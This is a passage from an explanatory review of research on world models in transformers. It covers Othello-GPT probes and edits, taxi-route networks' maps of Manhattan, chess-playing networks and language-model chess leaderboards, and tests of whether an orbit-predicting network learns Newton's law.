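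The original finding still holds, and others have since repeated it. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained similar networks on Othello and on variants with different rules, such as one in which only the outermost trapped discs flip. Linear probes could read the board in every game. In networks trained on two games at once, a probe made for one game could be used to edit the network's representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe. When one of the two games was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled, the representations of the two games matched closely after a rotation. *MetaOthello* also cites a 2025 replication by Yuan and Søgaard in other types of network.

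*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) adds that the directions for different squares and colours have structure in common, so the network represents the board as more than a set of 64 unrelated facts. The representation is more orderly than the heuristics that produce it. Othello-GPT has a world model that a bag of heuristics computes, although people often present "world model" and "bag of heuristics" as alternatives.

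### How much one can rely on it

Othello-GPT uses its internal representation of the board even for positions that can't arise in legal play. This is a reason to expect good results on unfamiliar boards, and a test score on familiar boards can't provide it.

The network uses an internal representation of the board but still sometimes predicts illegal moves. Garg ran the version trained on random games on 1,000 new games, and its top choice was illegal in 34 of 58,992 positions. At most 34 of the games therefore contained an error. That is impressive for a network that never saw a board, but a short program containing the rules would have made no errors. The network's error rate was higher after a pass, at 1.33%. The move lists don't mark passes, so the network has to infer from the moves that a player missed a turn.

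Checking only the network's top choice also understates its errors, because language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so even unlikely illegal moves are sometimes played. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves and found that it rises during the game, reaching 7.1%, or about one in fourteen, at move 58. Nanda and colleagues' probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game. The two findings may be related, but neither study tests this, and unmarked passes could explain some of the errors.

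Cao and colleagues tested whether the network's activity could warn people of an illegal move by measuring how far the activity shifts from one move to the next. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. The best of several refinements raised this to about 75%, which is still far too weak for an alarm. Probes trained on labelled examples of illegal moves did better, but labelling the examples requires the rules, and anyone who has the rules can check the moves directly.

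How well the network represents the board also depends on its training data. The version trained on expert games made far more illegal moves than the one trained on random games, and its board was harder to decode. Vafa and colleagues found that it often treats the same board as different states. It had about 180 times fewer games to learn from, and experts avoid most of the positions that random players reach, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more. Ordinary text is probably more like the expert games in that people don't write about situations at random.

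Li and colleagues proposed their definition of a world model in 2025 and gave Othello-GPT as an example of a network whose world model explains only part of its behaviour. The unexplained part is the problem for reliability, because knowing that an edit works in 94% of tests does little to identify the positions where it fails.

### Places, dates and objects in language models

Language models have no official board to compare with, but some of what they represent has a known answer. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, the names of places, people, creative works and news headlines. They trained linear probes to read each place's coordinates, or the relevant date, from the activity at the end of the name. The probes did well, but a name can give away a lot by itself. Garg therefore measured how well one can predict the same coordinates and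 dates from spelling alone. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average:

| What the probe predicts | From spelling alone | From Llama-2 (largest model) |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Dates of works of entertainment | 0.16 | 0.89 |
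| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Llama-2's activity clearly contains a rough map of the world that doesn't come from the names alone. There is no good evidence of a map of New York City, because the borough names and numbers in the addresses could account for the whole score.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt whether even the world map qualifies as learned in their sense. Counts of which words appear near each other already contain a crude version of geography, so a simple function of the data might produce a similar map. The map would then be less surprising, though still as useful. A bigger limitation for reliability is that cities stay where they are, so the map contains knowledge about the world but doesn't require the model to update a state, which was the hard part of Othello.

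Garg's check gives mixed results for other properties that researchers have read from language models. Probes trained on statements comparing two numbers distinguished true Spanish–English translations from false ones with 97% accuracy, compared with 49%, which is chance, from the wording alone. But probes that seemed to read a user's age, gender or education with 94–98% accuracy did little or no better than a classifier that used only the words of the conversation.

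In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model represents the positions of objects, a case closer to the Othello board. They gave Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its internal activity for above, below, left, right, in front and behind. When they reduced the activity to three dimensions, these directions combined as they would in real space. "Above" plus "left" pointed almost exactly the same way as "diagonally above and left", and the average similarity for four such pairs was 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. In the full activity the similarity was only about 0.4, so the neat geometry is a small part of what the model represents.

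Tehenan and colleagues also added these directions to the model's activity and asked it where the object was. The answer matched the edit in 100 of 100 tests for "above", "below" and "left", but in only 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind". Even the perfect scores are weaker evidence than the edits to Othello-GPT, because an answer counted as a success if it contained the right word, so an edit that only made the word "above" more likely would have passed. In Othello, the researchers changed a disc in the model's representation of the board and then checked its moves, which follow from the disc only through the rules of the game. An equivalent test would change the position of the cup in the model's representation and then ask what spills. Tehenan and colleagues didn't study movement, or whether the model keeps track of objects over time.

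In a 2021 study, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas tuned language models on short descriptions of actions that changed the state of a small artificial domain. Probes could then partly read the resulting state from the models' activity, with accuracy well above chance but far from perfect. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg use this as their example of a local world model, and say there is no evidence that the representation explains anything about how the models handle text on other subjects.

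## A network trained on taxi routes and its map of Manhattan

The edits to Othello-GPT show that the network uses its representation of the board. They don't show how often it treats different move sequences as equivalent when they lead to the same board. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues designed tests for this and applied them mainly to networks that predict a taxi's next turn. If such a network learned the streets from lists of turns, it would contain a map that nobody had programmed into it.

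### Routes as lists of turns

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets, counting each two-way street as two. Each street has one of eight compass directions, and a typical intersection has two exits. A training example gives the starting intersection, the destination, the turns (such as "N, NE, E") and an end marker. It does not indicate which intersections are next to each other.

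The city's taxi records contain only pickup and drop-off points, so the researchers had to generate the routes. They made three sets:

- 2.9 million shortest paths between the recorded points.
- 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, computed after adding random traffic delays to the streets.
- 91 million random walks, which start anywhere and take random legal turns. The destination is wherever the walk stops.

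They trained transformers of two sizes, with 89 million and 1.5 billion weights, on each set of routes and kept the one that predicted new routes better. The smaller model did better on shortest paths and the larger one on the other two sets.

### Same state, same continuations

The state here is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. As on the line of five positions, routes that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations. If two routes lead to different states, at least one continuation must be possible after one route but not the other, though the difference may appear only after several turns.

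In the version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, suppose that two boards differ only in one column, which has four free spaces on the first board and three on the second. Every sequence of up to three moves is legal on both boards. Distinguishing them requires dropping four disks into that column, because the fourth is legal only on the first board.

The tests therefore look at the shortest continuations that separate two states. A network gives every continuation some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if each of its turns gets more than 1%. They then compute three scores:

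- Compression precision uses pairs of routes that reach the same state. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the network accepts after the first route and check whether it also accepts them after the second. A pair passes only if all 30 do, and the score is the share of pairs that pass.
- Distinction recall uses pairs that reach different states. It is the share of truly separating continuations that the network accepts after the right route and rejects after the other.
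- Distinction precision uses the same kind of pair. Of the continuations that the network accepts after one route only, it is the share that really are legal after that route only.

The Connect Four player that picks columns at random makes legal moves more than 99% of the time, but it accepts every continuation after every history. Because it never distinguishes between boards, its compression is perfect and its distinction recall is 0.

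The taxi networks scored as follows:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by a probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks look excellent on the older measures, shown in the first two columns of results. The first network also found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of intersections. But in nine out of ten cases where two routes led to the same state, it accepted some continuation after one route and rejected it after the other.

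Distinction recall is a partly unfair test of the shortest-path networks, which score low on it. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it would reject many legal continuations. The compression test doesn't have this problem, because the shortest route from an intersection to the destination is the same however the taxi reached that intersection.

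The random-walk network comes much closer to a perfect result than its compression precision of 0.50 suggests. If the 30 continuations passed or failed independently, each would need a 97.7% chance of passing for half the pairs to pass. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% also raises the network's compression precision to 0.79 and leaves its distinction scores at 1.00 and 0.97. At 0.0001%, compression is nearly perfect, but distinction recall falls to 0.11, so Vafa and colleagues are right that no threshold gives a perfect result. The shortest-path networks do badly at every threshold. Balogh and Jelasity later avoided the threshold by searching for histories that lead a chess network to an illegal move.

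### Detours

To see whether incoherence matters in practice, Vafa and colleagues forced the taxi off its route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. They always left a way to reach the destination within the length limit. The share of valid routes was:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
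| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

At a 1% detour rate, about a third of routes would include at least one detour (1 − 0.99³⁹ ≈ 32%), because the held-out shortest paths average about 39 turns. The shortest-path network's success rate fell by 33 points, so almost any detour was apparently enough to ruin the route. Replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn did nearly as much damage, with 69% of routes valid at the same rate, so the result doesn't depend on choosing the worst turn.

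The random-walk network was far more robust, most likely because its training routes covered many more situations. A shortest path never includes a wrong turn, so a network trained on such paths has no examples of recovering from one. The random-walk network also had many more weights than the shortest-path network and 39 times as much data. But the noisy-path network was as large as the random-walk network and had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network, and the additional data of the same kind didn't make it any more robust.

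Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello when they tested the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction, while the version trained on expert games scored 0.00 for compression. With a 10% rate of random detours, 97% of the first version's games stayed legal, compared with only 5% of the second's.

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, separated the effect of the training data's coverage from that of its quantity. They fine-tuned a language model with 9 billion weights on either random walks or optimal plans, using equal numbers of each, for the tasks of stacking blocks and delivering packages. After training on random walks, the model ranked every legal action above every illegal one in about 81% of test plans, compared with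 about 9% after training on optimal plans.

On problems with six blocks, one more than in training, 72% of the random-walk model's plans contained only legal actions, but none reached the goal. The model trained on optimal plans reached it 59% of the time. The random walks were at most five steps long and often doubled back. When Emami and colleagues prevented walks from revisiting a state, the goal rate with six blocks rose to 53%, but the model became much worse at ranking legal actions first. Which training data gives good coverage therefore depends on what people want the system to do.

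Changing what the network predicts has helped less than changing the routes. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer can look back at every earlier token, so ordinary training doesn't force it to summarise the past as a state. They also train the network's internal activity to be predictable from its previous activity and the latest token. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried a related method, predicting up to eight turns ahead, on the shortest-path taxi data. Compression precision rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, and the share of valid routes at a 1% detour rate rose from 69% to 73%.

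### Drawing the network's map

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They had the network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. Their program followed each route on the true map as long as the turns were legal. At an illegal turn, it added a new street in that direction, ending at the nearby intersection that allowed the largest number of the following turns. The result looked little like Manhattan. Some streets labelled northwest ran east, and others would have needed flyovers to cross other streets.

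A network with a perfect map might still make occasional errors. As a control, Vafa and colleagues took routes from the true map and changed random turns at the network's error rate. The program drew a much more accurate map from these routes than from the network's, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same network. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's position correctly from the network's activity on at least 90% of visits. They then subtracted the activity for the taxi's position and added the activity for another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network's next turn was correct for the new position. Without the edit, the next turn was never correct for that position, and when they added the activity for a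 random intersection instead, it was correct in 8% of tests.

The network also represents how the streets connect. When the researchers activated one intersection and supplied a move, the correct next intersection gained the most activity for 77% of streets. A separate "compass" represents the direction of the destination. Without it, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the taxi reached 23% of distant destinations, down from 94%.

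The network made most of its illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents 4,516 intersections largely within 244 dimensions, so their patterns of activity overlap. If the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger than it, and the network may then choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. Confusing two intersections often does no harm, because those with the most similar patterns tend to have the same exits. Most illegal turns happened when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1% of the states in training-style routes met both conditions.

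The finding also explains why the noise control was misleading. The control changed turns at random, but a driver who has a perfect map and is wrong about their location makes turns that fit the streets somewhere else. A program that assumes the driver is right about their location will draw strange streets to account for those turns.

Beckmann and colleagues also reinterpret the compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the network had located both routes at the correct shared intersection. The errors arose later, as the network continued the routes. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. So for this network, the test largely measures whether it can continue along a long, unfamiliar route without making errors.

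This overturns Vafa and colleagues' conclusion about the random-walk network's map, but not their conclusion about its behaviour. A passenger gets the same illegal turn whether the network's map or its estimate of the taxi's position is wrong. Beckmann and colleagues raised the share of legal rides from 91.5% to 97.3% by strengthening the signal for the true position after every move. But this requires tracking the taxi on the real street map, and anyone who can do that could look up the legal turns instead.

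The conclusion about shortest-path training is better supported. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths, compared with 99.6% in the one trained on random walks.

### Seating puzzles and current language models

The taxi networks are all small by current standards and learned only routes. To test general language models, Vafa and colleagues used a puzzle with three people and three seats. The puzzle's state is the set of seatings that the statements so far allow. "A is in seat 1, B is in seat 2" and "C is in seat 3, A is in seat 1" leave the same single seating, so a model should accept any further statement after both or after neither.

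GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fully determined the seating, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. According to the study's text, no model scored above 0.40 on compression, but the detailed results list Qwen 1.5 (110B) at 0.53. For each pair, the models had to judge up to five further statements, and one inconsistent judgment meant failure. These results show that a model can solve puzzles correctly and still judge statements inconsistently, but the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

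More recent tests of related properties in language models have had mixed results. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that strong reasoning models gave probabilities that mostly obeyed the basic rules of probability within a single conversation, but that models' answers in separate conversations often broke those rules. This resembles a compression failure, since the facts stay the same and only the context changes.

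Newer models find maps much easier when the whole map is in the prompt. In *Before We Trust Them* (2026), GPT-5 found a valid route on every such map, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on all but the easy ones. In *Thinking on Maps* (2025), models had to explore a map before answering questions about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 79% right, and GPT-5.2 generally got less than half right. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the second is closer to what the taxi networks had to do because it requires a model to build its own record of the map.

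Other tests concern the transition rule. *From Word to World* (2025) tested how well models predict the next state of simulated environments described in text. In an environment based on science tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 57% of its predictions right, and 73% after seeing three examples. In *World Agent* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave eight models tools for updating an explicit world as a story unfolded. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash met 74% of the requirements for individual events and other items but 58% of those for how events relate, such as a courier having to deliver a card before a guard uses it to open a gate. Every model did worst on causal relations. Even with an explicit record of the state, a model can reach the right final state through an impossible sequence of events.

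None of these studies repeats the compression and distinction tests exactly, and for most uses of language models this would be impossible, because the tests need a world with a finite number of states and exact rules, so that researchers know which histories end in the same state. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) adapts the idea to ordinary prompts by requiring a model's whole range of responses to match when two prompts have the same intent. Someone then has to judge which prompts have the same intent, without exact rules to decide it. Vafa and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether what a network has learned transfers to new tasks.

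## Language models playing chess

Anyone can play chess with an ordinary chatbot, and the rules of chess are exact. People can therefore use the same rules to test both general language models and small networks trained only on chess.

Whether a move is legal depends on the whole board. Suppose White has a king on e1 and a knight on e2, Black has a rook on e8, and the squares between the rook and the knight are empty. Every knight move is illegal because it would expose the king to the rook. A pawn on e5 would block the rook and make the knight's moves legal. A player who has lost track of the rook, six squares away, may well move the knight illegally.

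The legal moves also depend on the game's history. A player can castle, moving the king and a rook together, only if neither piece has moved before, so two boards that look identical can have different legal moves. Unlike "stay" in the example of a line of five positions, no chess move is always legal, so a player needs some information about the state to keep playing legally.

A test of legal play measures different abilities depending on what the model is given. A model that gets only the moves so far has to work out the position and then apply the rules. If it gets the current board, it only has to apply the rules. If it also gets a list of the legal moves, it only has to copy one.

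### An opponent that tries to provoke illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on chess moves alone, one for each combination of six sets of games and four training methods. Each network has 86 million weights and the same design as GPT-2. A move such as "e2e4" gives the squares that a piece leaves and enters, but not which piece moves.

In ordinary training, the network learns to predict the move that someone played. If the players were good, the network can't learn to tell illegal moves from bad ones, because both are rare or absent. A second method therefore trains the network to give equal probability to every piece that can move and then, once a piece is chosen, to every square it can reach. The other two methods each add a board-reading probe to one of the first two and train it together with the network.

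The researchers then had each network play Black against a program that makes only legal moves. For each move available to White, the program looks up how probable the network's illegal replies would be. It plays the move that makes the likeliest illegal reply as probable as possible. In a variant of this attack, it maximises the total probability of all illegal replies. The network answers with its top choice, and the attack succeeds if that choice breaks the rules. Each network played 1,000 games, starting from ten-move openings taken from its own training data. These are the results for ordinary training, using the variant:

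| Training games | Legal moves in new games | Games failed against random moves | Games failed against the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.1% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67% | 99% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.4% | 82% | 100% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 99.8% | 15% | 64% |
| 16 million by people online | 99.9% | 11% | 48% |

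Across all four training methods, the networks trained on the three largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in new games, but none of the 24 networks was sound. How often a network fails depends heavily on the attack. Balogh and Jelasity also tried detours like those of Vafa and colleagues, in which the opponent plays the move the network ranks lowest. These generally caused failures about as often as random moves did, so a network that withstands detours may still fail easily under other attacks.

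An attack also counted as successful if the network wrongly declared the game over. Under the basic attack, the network trained on 10 million random games made this error in 50% of games and an illegal move in 45%. Both errors break the rules, but wrongly declaring the game over is weaker evidence that a network has lost track of the pieces.

The network trained on 16 million human games looks the safest, probably in part because it plays well. Its games against random moves lasted only about 50 moves after the opening, counting both players' moves, compared with 107 for the network trained on 10 million random games. That gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. Balogh and Jelasity also suspected that it was steering games towards familiar positions, so they started new games with random legal moves that were not in its training data.

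The basic attack succeeded against this network in about 38% of games after familiar openings, 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60 (30 by each player). After 60 random moves, even an opponent that kept moving at random made the network fail in half of the games. If the network's errors in ordinary games were independent, a legal-move rate of 99.85% would mean an illegal move in only about 10% of games of average length (70 moves).

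Training on all the legal moves didn't solve the problem. The network trained this way on the human games failed against the variant attack 95% of the time. Such networks don't learn to win, so their games run long. Many of the networks suddenly became unreliable after 150 moves, the length of the longest training games. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the networks don't represent the board independently of the game's length. A more mundane explanation is that GPT-2's design learns a separate code for each place in a sequence, and these networks had no training on the later places. Another 24 networks with the newer LLaMA design, which handles places differently, were slightly less sound overall but could sometimes play legally beyond move 150.

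### Does the network use the board?

In 2024, Adam Karvonen reported that networks trained on chess games form a world model much like Othello-GPT's. Karvonen used linear probes to read the board from a network's activity and then edited that activity, for example to remove a piece. The network's moves mostly changed to fit the edited board.

Balogh and Jelasity used two of Karvonen's sets of games, and their probes were about as accurate, but they concluded that the board has little effect on the moves. They give several reasons:

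- Training the network and the probe together made the board far easier to read but hardly made the network safer. With 10 million random games, the probe's accuracy on squares with pieces rose from 88% to 100%, while the basic attack still succeeded about 97% of the time.
- An opponent that tried to make the probe misread the board caused fewer failures in this network than random moves did, at 54% compared with 67%.
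- When that opponent did provoke an illegal move from the network trained on human games, the move was legal on the board that the probe read in only 19% of cases. A misread board therefore can't explain most of the errors.
- The changes in activity that would most affect the probe's reading had almost nothing in common with those that would most affect the predicted move.

These findings are more compatible with Karvonen's than they seem. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last of the network's twelve layers. The earlier layers may already have used the board to find a move, and the copy that remains in the last layer needn't affect the prediction. Othello-GPT responded to edits because later layers could still use the edited board. Balogh and Jelasity made no such edits, so Karvonen's experiment is the more direct test of whether the board affects the network's moves, at least in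 ordinary games.

A network might also represent every piece correctly and still make an illegal move because it applies the rules about checks and pins badly. The most common errors included moving a blocked or pinned piece and breaking rules such as the ban on jumping over other pieces. Only moving from an empty square or moving an opponent's piece clearly indicates that the network has the board wrong, and the strongest attack provoked relatively more of the other errors. Tracking the pieces but misapplying the rules would be the reverse of the failure in the taxi network trained on random walks, which had an accurate map but lost track of the taxi.

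### From chat games to leaderboards

Language models are trained on text that includes the rules of chess and many games, so most chatbots can state the rules. In 2025 Marcus and the computer scientist Mathieu Acher reported that leading chatbots still made illegal moves. In a chat game, the model typically gets only the moves, and the person playing decides whether to allow another try after an illegal one. In *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess*, one player who tried that year's major models reported that only Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 finished a game without hallucinating.

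Most formal tests give the model the board position. In *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024), models received each position as a line of text. GPT-4o answered 12.7% of 1,000 puzzles with an illegal move, and Claude 3 Opus did so on 46.4%.

*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) gave models even more help. At each turn, a model could request the current board and a list of the legal moves, and it had three attempts at each step to give a valid response. It did not get the history of the game, and its opponent moved at random. Models without special training in reasoning still lost 72% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, compared with 24% for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

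These failures are weak evidence of how well the models track the board, since a model only had to request the list and copy a move from it. The best models did this easily, and o3 won all 30 of its games at its medium reasoning setting. At the low setting, it also played a chess engine and earned an estimated Elo rating of 758, slightly above the average player on the website Chess.com. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. By September 2025, Saplin was reporting in *Can LLMs Play Chess?* that GPT-5 could beat an average Chess.com player.

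Kaggle's Game Arena, which began in August 2025, pits the models against each other. In its first tournament, they received the position and the earlier moves as text but no list of legal moves, and they forfeited after four illegal attempts at the same move. The Spectator reported that o3 beat Grok 4 in the final. It judged the games much better than those of a couple of years earlier, although serious errors still appeared after the opening. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the rankings by February 2026.

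The newest results come from *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard with models released as recently as November 2026. Models get the board in two text formats, the earlier moves and their own previous reasoning, but no list of legal moves. They can retry once after an illegal move, and a second illegal attempt loses the game. The ratings approximate those of human players on Lichess, with a player that moves at random fixed at 400:

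| Model and reasoning setting | Released | Legal on first try | Games | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 99.6% | 118 | 1643 |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 83.5% | 211 | −53 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | December 2025 | 97.5% | 68 | 645 |
| GPT-5.2, high | December 2025 | 99.7% | 62 | 1072 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 99.5% | 61 | 1996 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 98.2% | 11 | 1867 |
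| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 99.8% | 13 | 2243 |

Some of these samples are small, but models have clearly improved since GPT-4o, and some recent publications are already out of date. *ChessArena* (Liu, He et al., 2026) reported in July that none of 13 models could beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players, but it tested older models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Maia-1100 is rated 1628 on the leaderboard, well below GPT-6 Astra.

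GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in 2023, is an exception. It uses no separate reasoning, but it makes legal moves as often as GPT-6 Astra and plays stronger chess than GPT-5.2. The ordinary chat version of GPT-3.5 from the same year made legal moves only 75.6% of the time. The most likely explanation is a difference in training. Tuning the model for conversation may have weakened an ability it already had. A model doesn't have to be the newest or most generally capable to make legal moves at a high rate.

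A less dependable source, *ChessBench* (2026), is Claude's July summary of another leaderboard. It leaves out whether models saw the board or could retry. The leaderboard multiplies a model's share of legal moves by its share of games without an illegal move. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.915, so at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest player, scored 0.810.

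The summary's main evidence that models lack an adequate internal board is that giving Claude Opus a list of legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. But a model with the list doesn't need to track the board or apply the rules, so the improvement can't show which of the two it had failed to do. Even with the list, 27% of the moves were illegal, and neither failure can explain those errors. The 8% is also hard to reconcile with *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, where at least 85% of the moves were legal for every version of Claude Opus with more than ten games. The low figure may be due more to the test's format than to the model's chess ability.

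### Are rare errors good enough?

In a game where it makes 40 moves, GPT-4o would almost certainly attempt an illegal one. GPT-6 Astra would do so in about 18% of such games, if its errors are independent (1 − 0.995⁴⁰). If a retry were no more likely to fail than any other attempt, GPT-6 Astra would forfeit only about one game in a thousand. The true forfeit rate is probably higher, because a position that causes one error may well cause another.

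This is real progress, and it counts against a strong version of Marcus's second premise. Language models can correctly apply a complicated set of rules to mostly unfamiliar positions more than 99% of the time. But Marcus's definition of a world model requires a persistent record. The leaderboard gives the model a fresh copy of the board at every turn, so it doesn't test whether the model could have kept that record itself.

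GPT-6 Astra's average also comes from ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity's network trained on human games made 99.85% legal moves in such games, slightly more than GPT-6 Astra makes, yet it failed in 86% of attacks after random openings. The two models aren't closely comparable, since the small network was never shown the board and GPT-6 Astra can reason before it moves. Still, the result shows that a model can have an excellent average and usually fail in a large set of positions. The attack needs the probabilities of a network's possible replies. A company can keep those private, which makes the bad positions harder to find but doesn't remove them.

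Playing legal moves is also a fairly low standard. GPT-5.2 at its high setting makes legal moves more often than Claude Fable 5.2 but is a much weaker player. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) gives models positions in which only one move is best. When it came out, every leading model solved less than 40% of the puzzles, while the best two of five human players solved 75% of a small sample. *Beyond Accuracy* (Song, Wang and Cao, 2025) instead tests consistency, by checking whether a model evaluates a position the same way after a transformation of the board that shouldn't affect the answer. *Tracking World States with Language Models* proposes comparing the legal moves in the position a model predicts with those in the true position. This can show that the model is wrong about the board even when its next move happens to be legal.

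Reasoning seems to help models play legal moves. GPT-5.2's rate of illegal moves fell from 2.5% without reasoning to 0.3% at the high reasoning setting, and GPT-5.1's fell from 3.9% to 0.3%. Writing out steps lets a model check a move against the position before playing it. If that explains the improvement, the model keeps track of the game partly in text that people could in principle read, and the choice between an explicit and an emergent world model is less clear-cut than it seems.

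### Leaving the board to a program

A language model that can call a chess program doesn't need to track the board internally to play well. The program can store the position, reject illegal moves and even choose the best move. *A Harness for LLM Chess* argues that language models play badly mostly because people prompt them badly, and describes software that tracks the board and enforces the rules for them. As with MuZero, no illegal move can reach the board, however often the model proposes one.

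Queen, which researchers at Princeton released in October 2026, goes further by putting the chess program inside the language model. It passes the position through a network taken from the engine Leela Chess Zero, and a small language model turns the result into a move and an explanation. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen has an Elo rating of 2697, close to that of the best human players. The engine's network rates 2987 by itself. Without it, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. A system can therefore explain grandmaster moves fluently even when its language model can barely play. The result doesn't show how well a language model could learn to play alone, because this one learned to rely on the engine.

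A language model that can call a chess program still has to give it the right position and use it when needed. If a user describes a game in words and the model passes on the wrong position, the program will return a good move for that position rather than for the user's game. Lenat and Marcus had the same trouble when GPT-3 translated English into Cyc's language. In Kolasani and colleagues' tests, every model could request a complete list of legal moves, but many still failed to make a legal move.

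## Predicting planetary orbits with and without Newton's law

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict planets' positions very accurately. Later that century, Isaac Newton derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also covers falling objects and tides. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict orbits learns only to predict them, as Kepler did, or also learns Newton's law. They gave the network new questions about the same planets, whereas in the taxi and chess tests, networks were mostly evaluated on the task they were trained for.

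### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The network received positions at regular intervals, but no masses, speeds or forces, and had to predict the next position. It predicted positions in new systems very accurately, with an R² (the share of the variation in positions that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here, because a planet usually moves little between observations, and repeating the last position would score about 0.998. But the network's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

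None of this requires forces. The software that produced the training orbits solved Kepler's equation instead:

M = E − e sin E

Here M grows steadily with time, e measures how elongated the ellipse is, and E is an angle that gives the planet's position on it. A network could in principle match all the data in a similar way.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues call their test an inductive bias probe. The labelling test on the line of five positions was its simplest form. For orbits it works as follows:

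1. Choose a world model to test for. Here the state is six numbers: the masses of the planet and star, and the planet's position and velocity relative to the star, each in two dimensions.
2. Take one point from each of 100 sequences and label it with a weighted sum of the six numbers.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these labels, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. Record the copy's predictions for many other sequences.
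5. Repeat with 99 more labelled sets. Then check whether sequences with similar states get similar predictions, as they do from a simple learner that receives the six numbers directly.

The probe measures only whether predictions depend on the state, not whether they are right, because a hundred labels are compatible with many rules. The orbit network did poorly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

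### Five wrong formulas

The force test is easier to picture. By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To summarise the results, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers.

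The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and all five were wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the star's mass. When the predictions came from a learner with access to the true state, the search returned the inverse-square law all five times.

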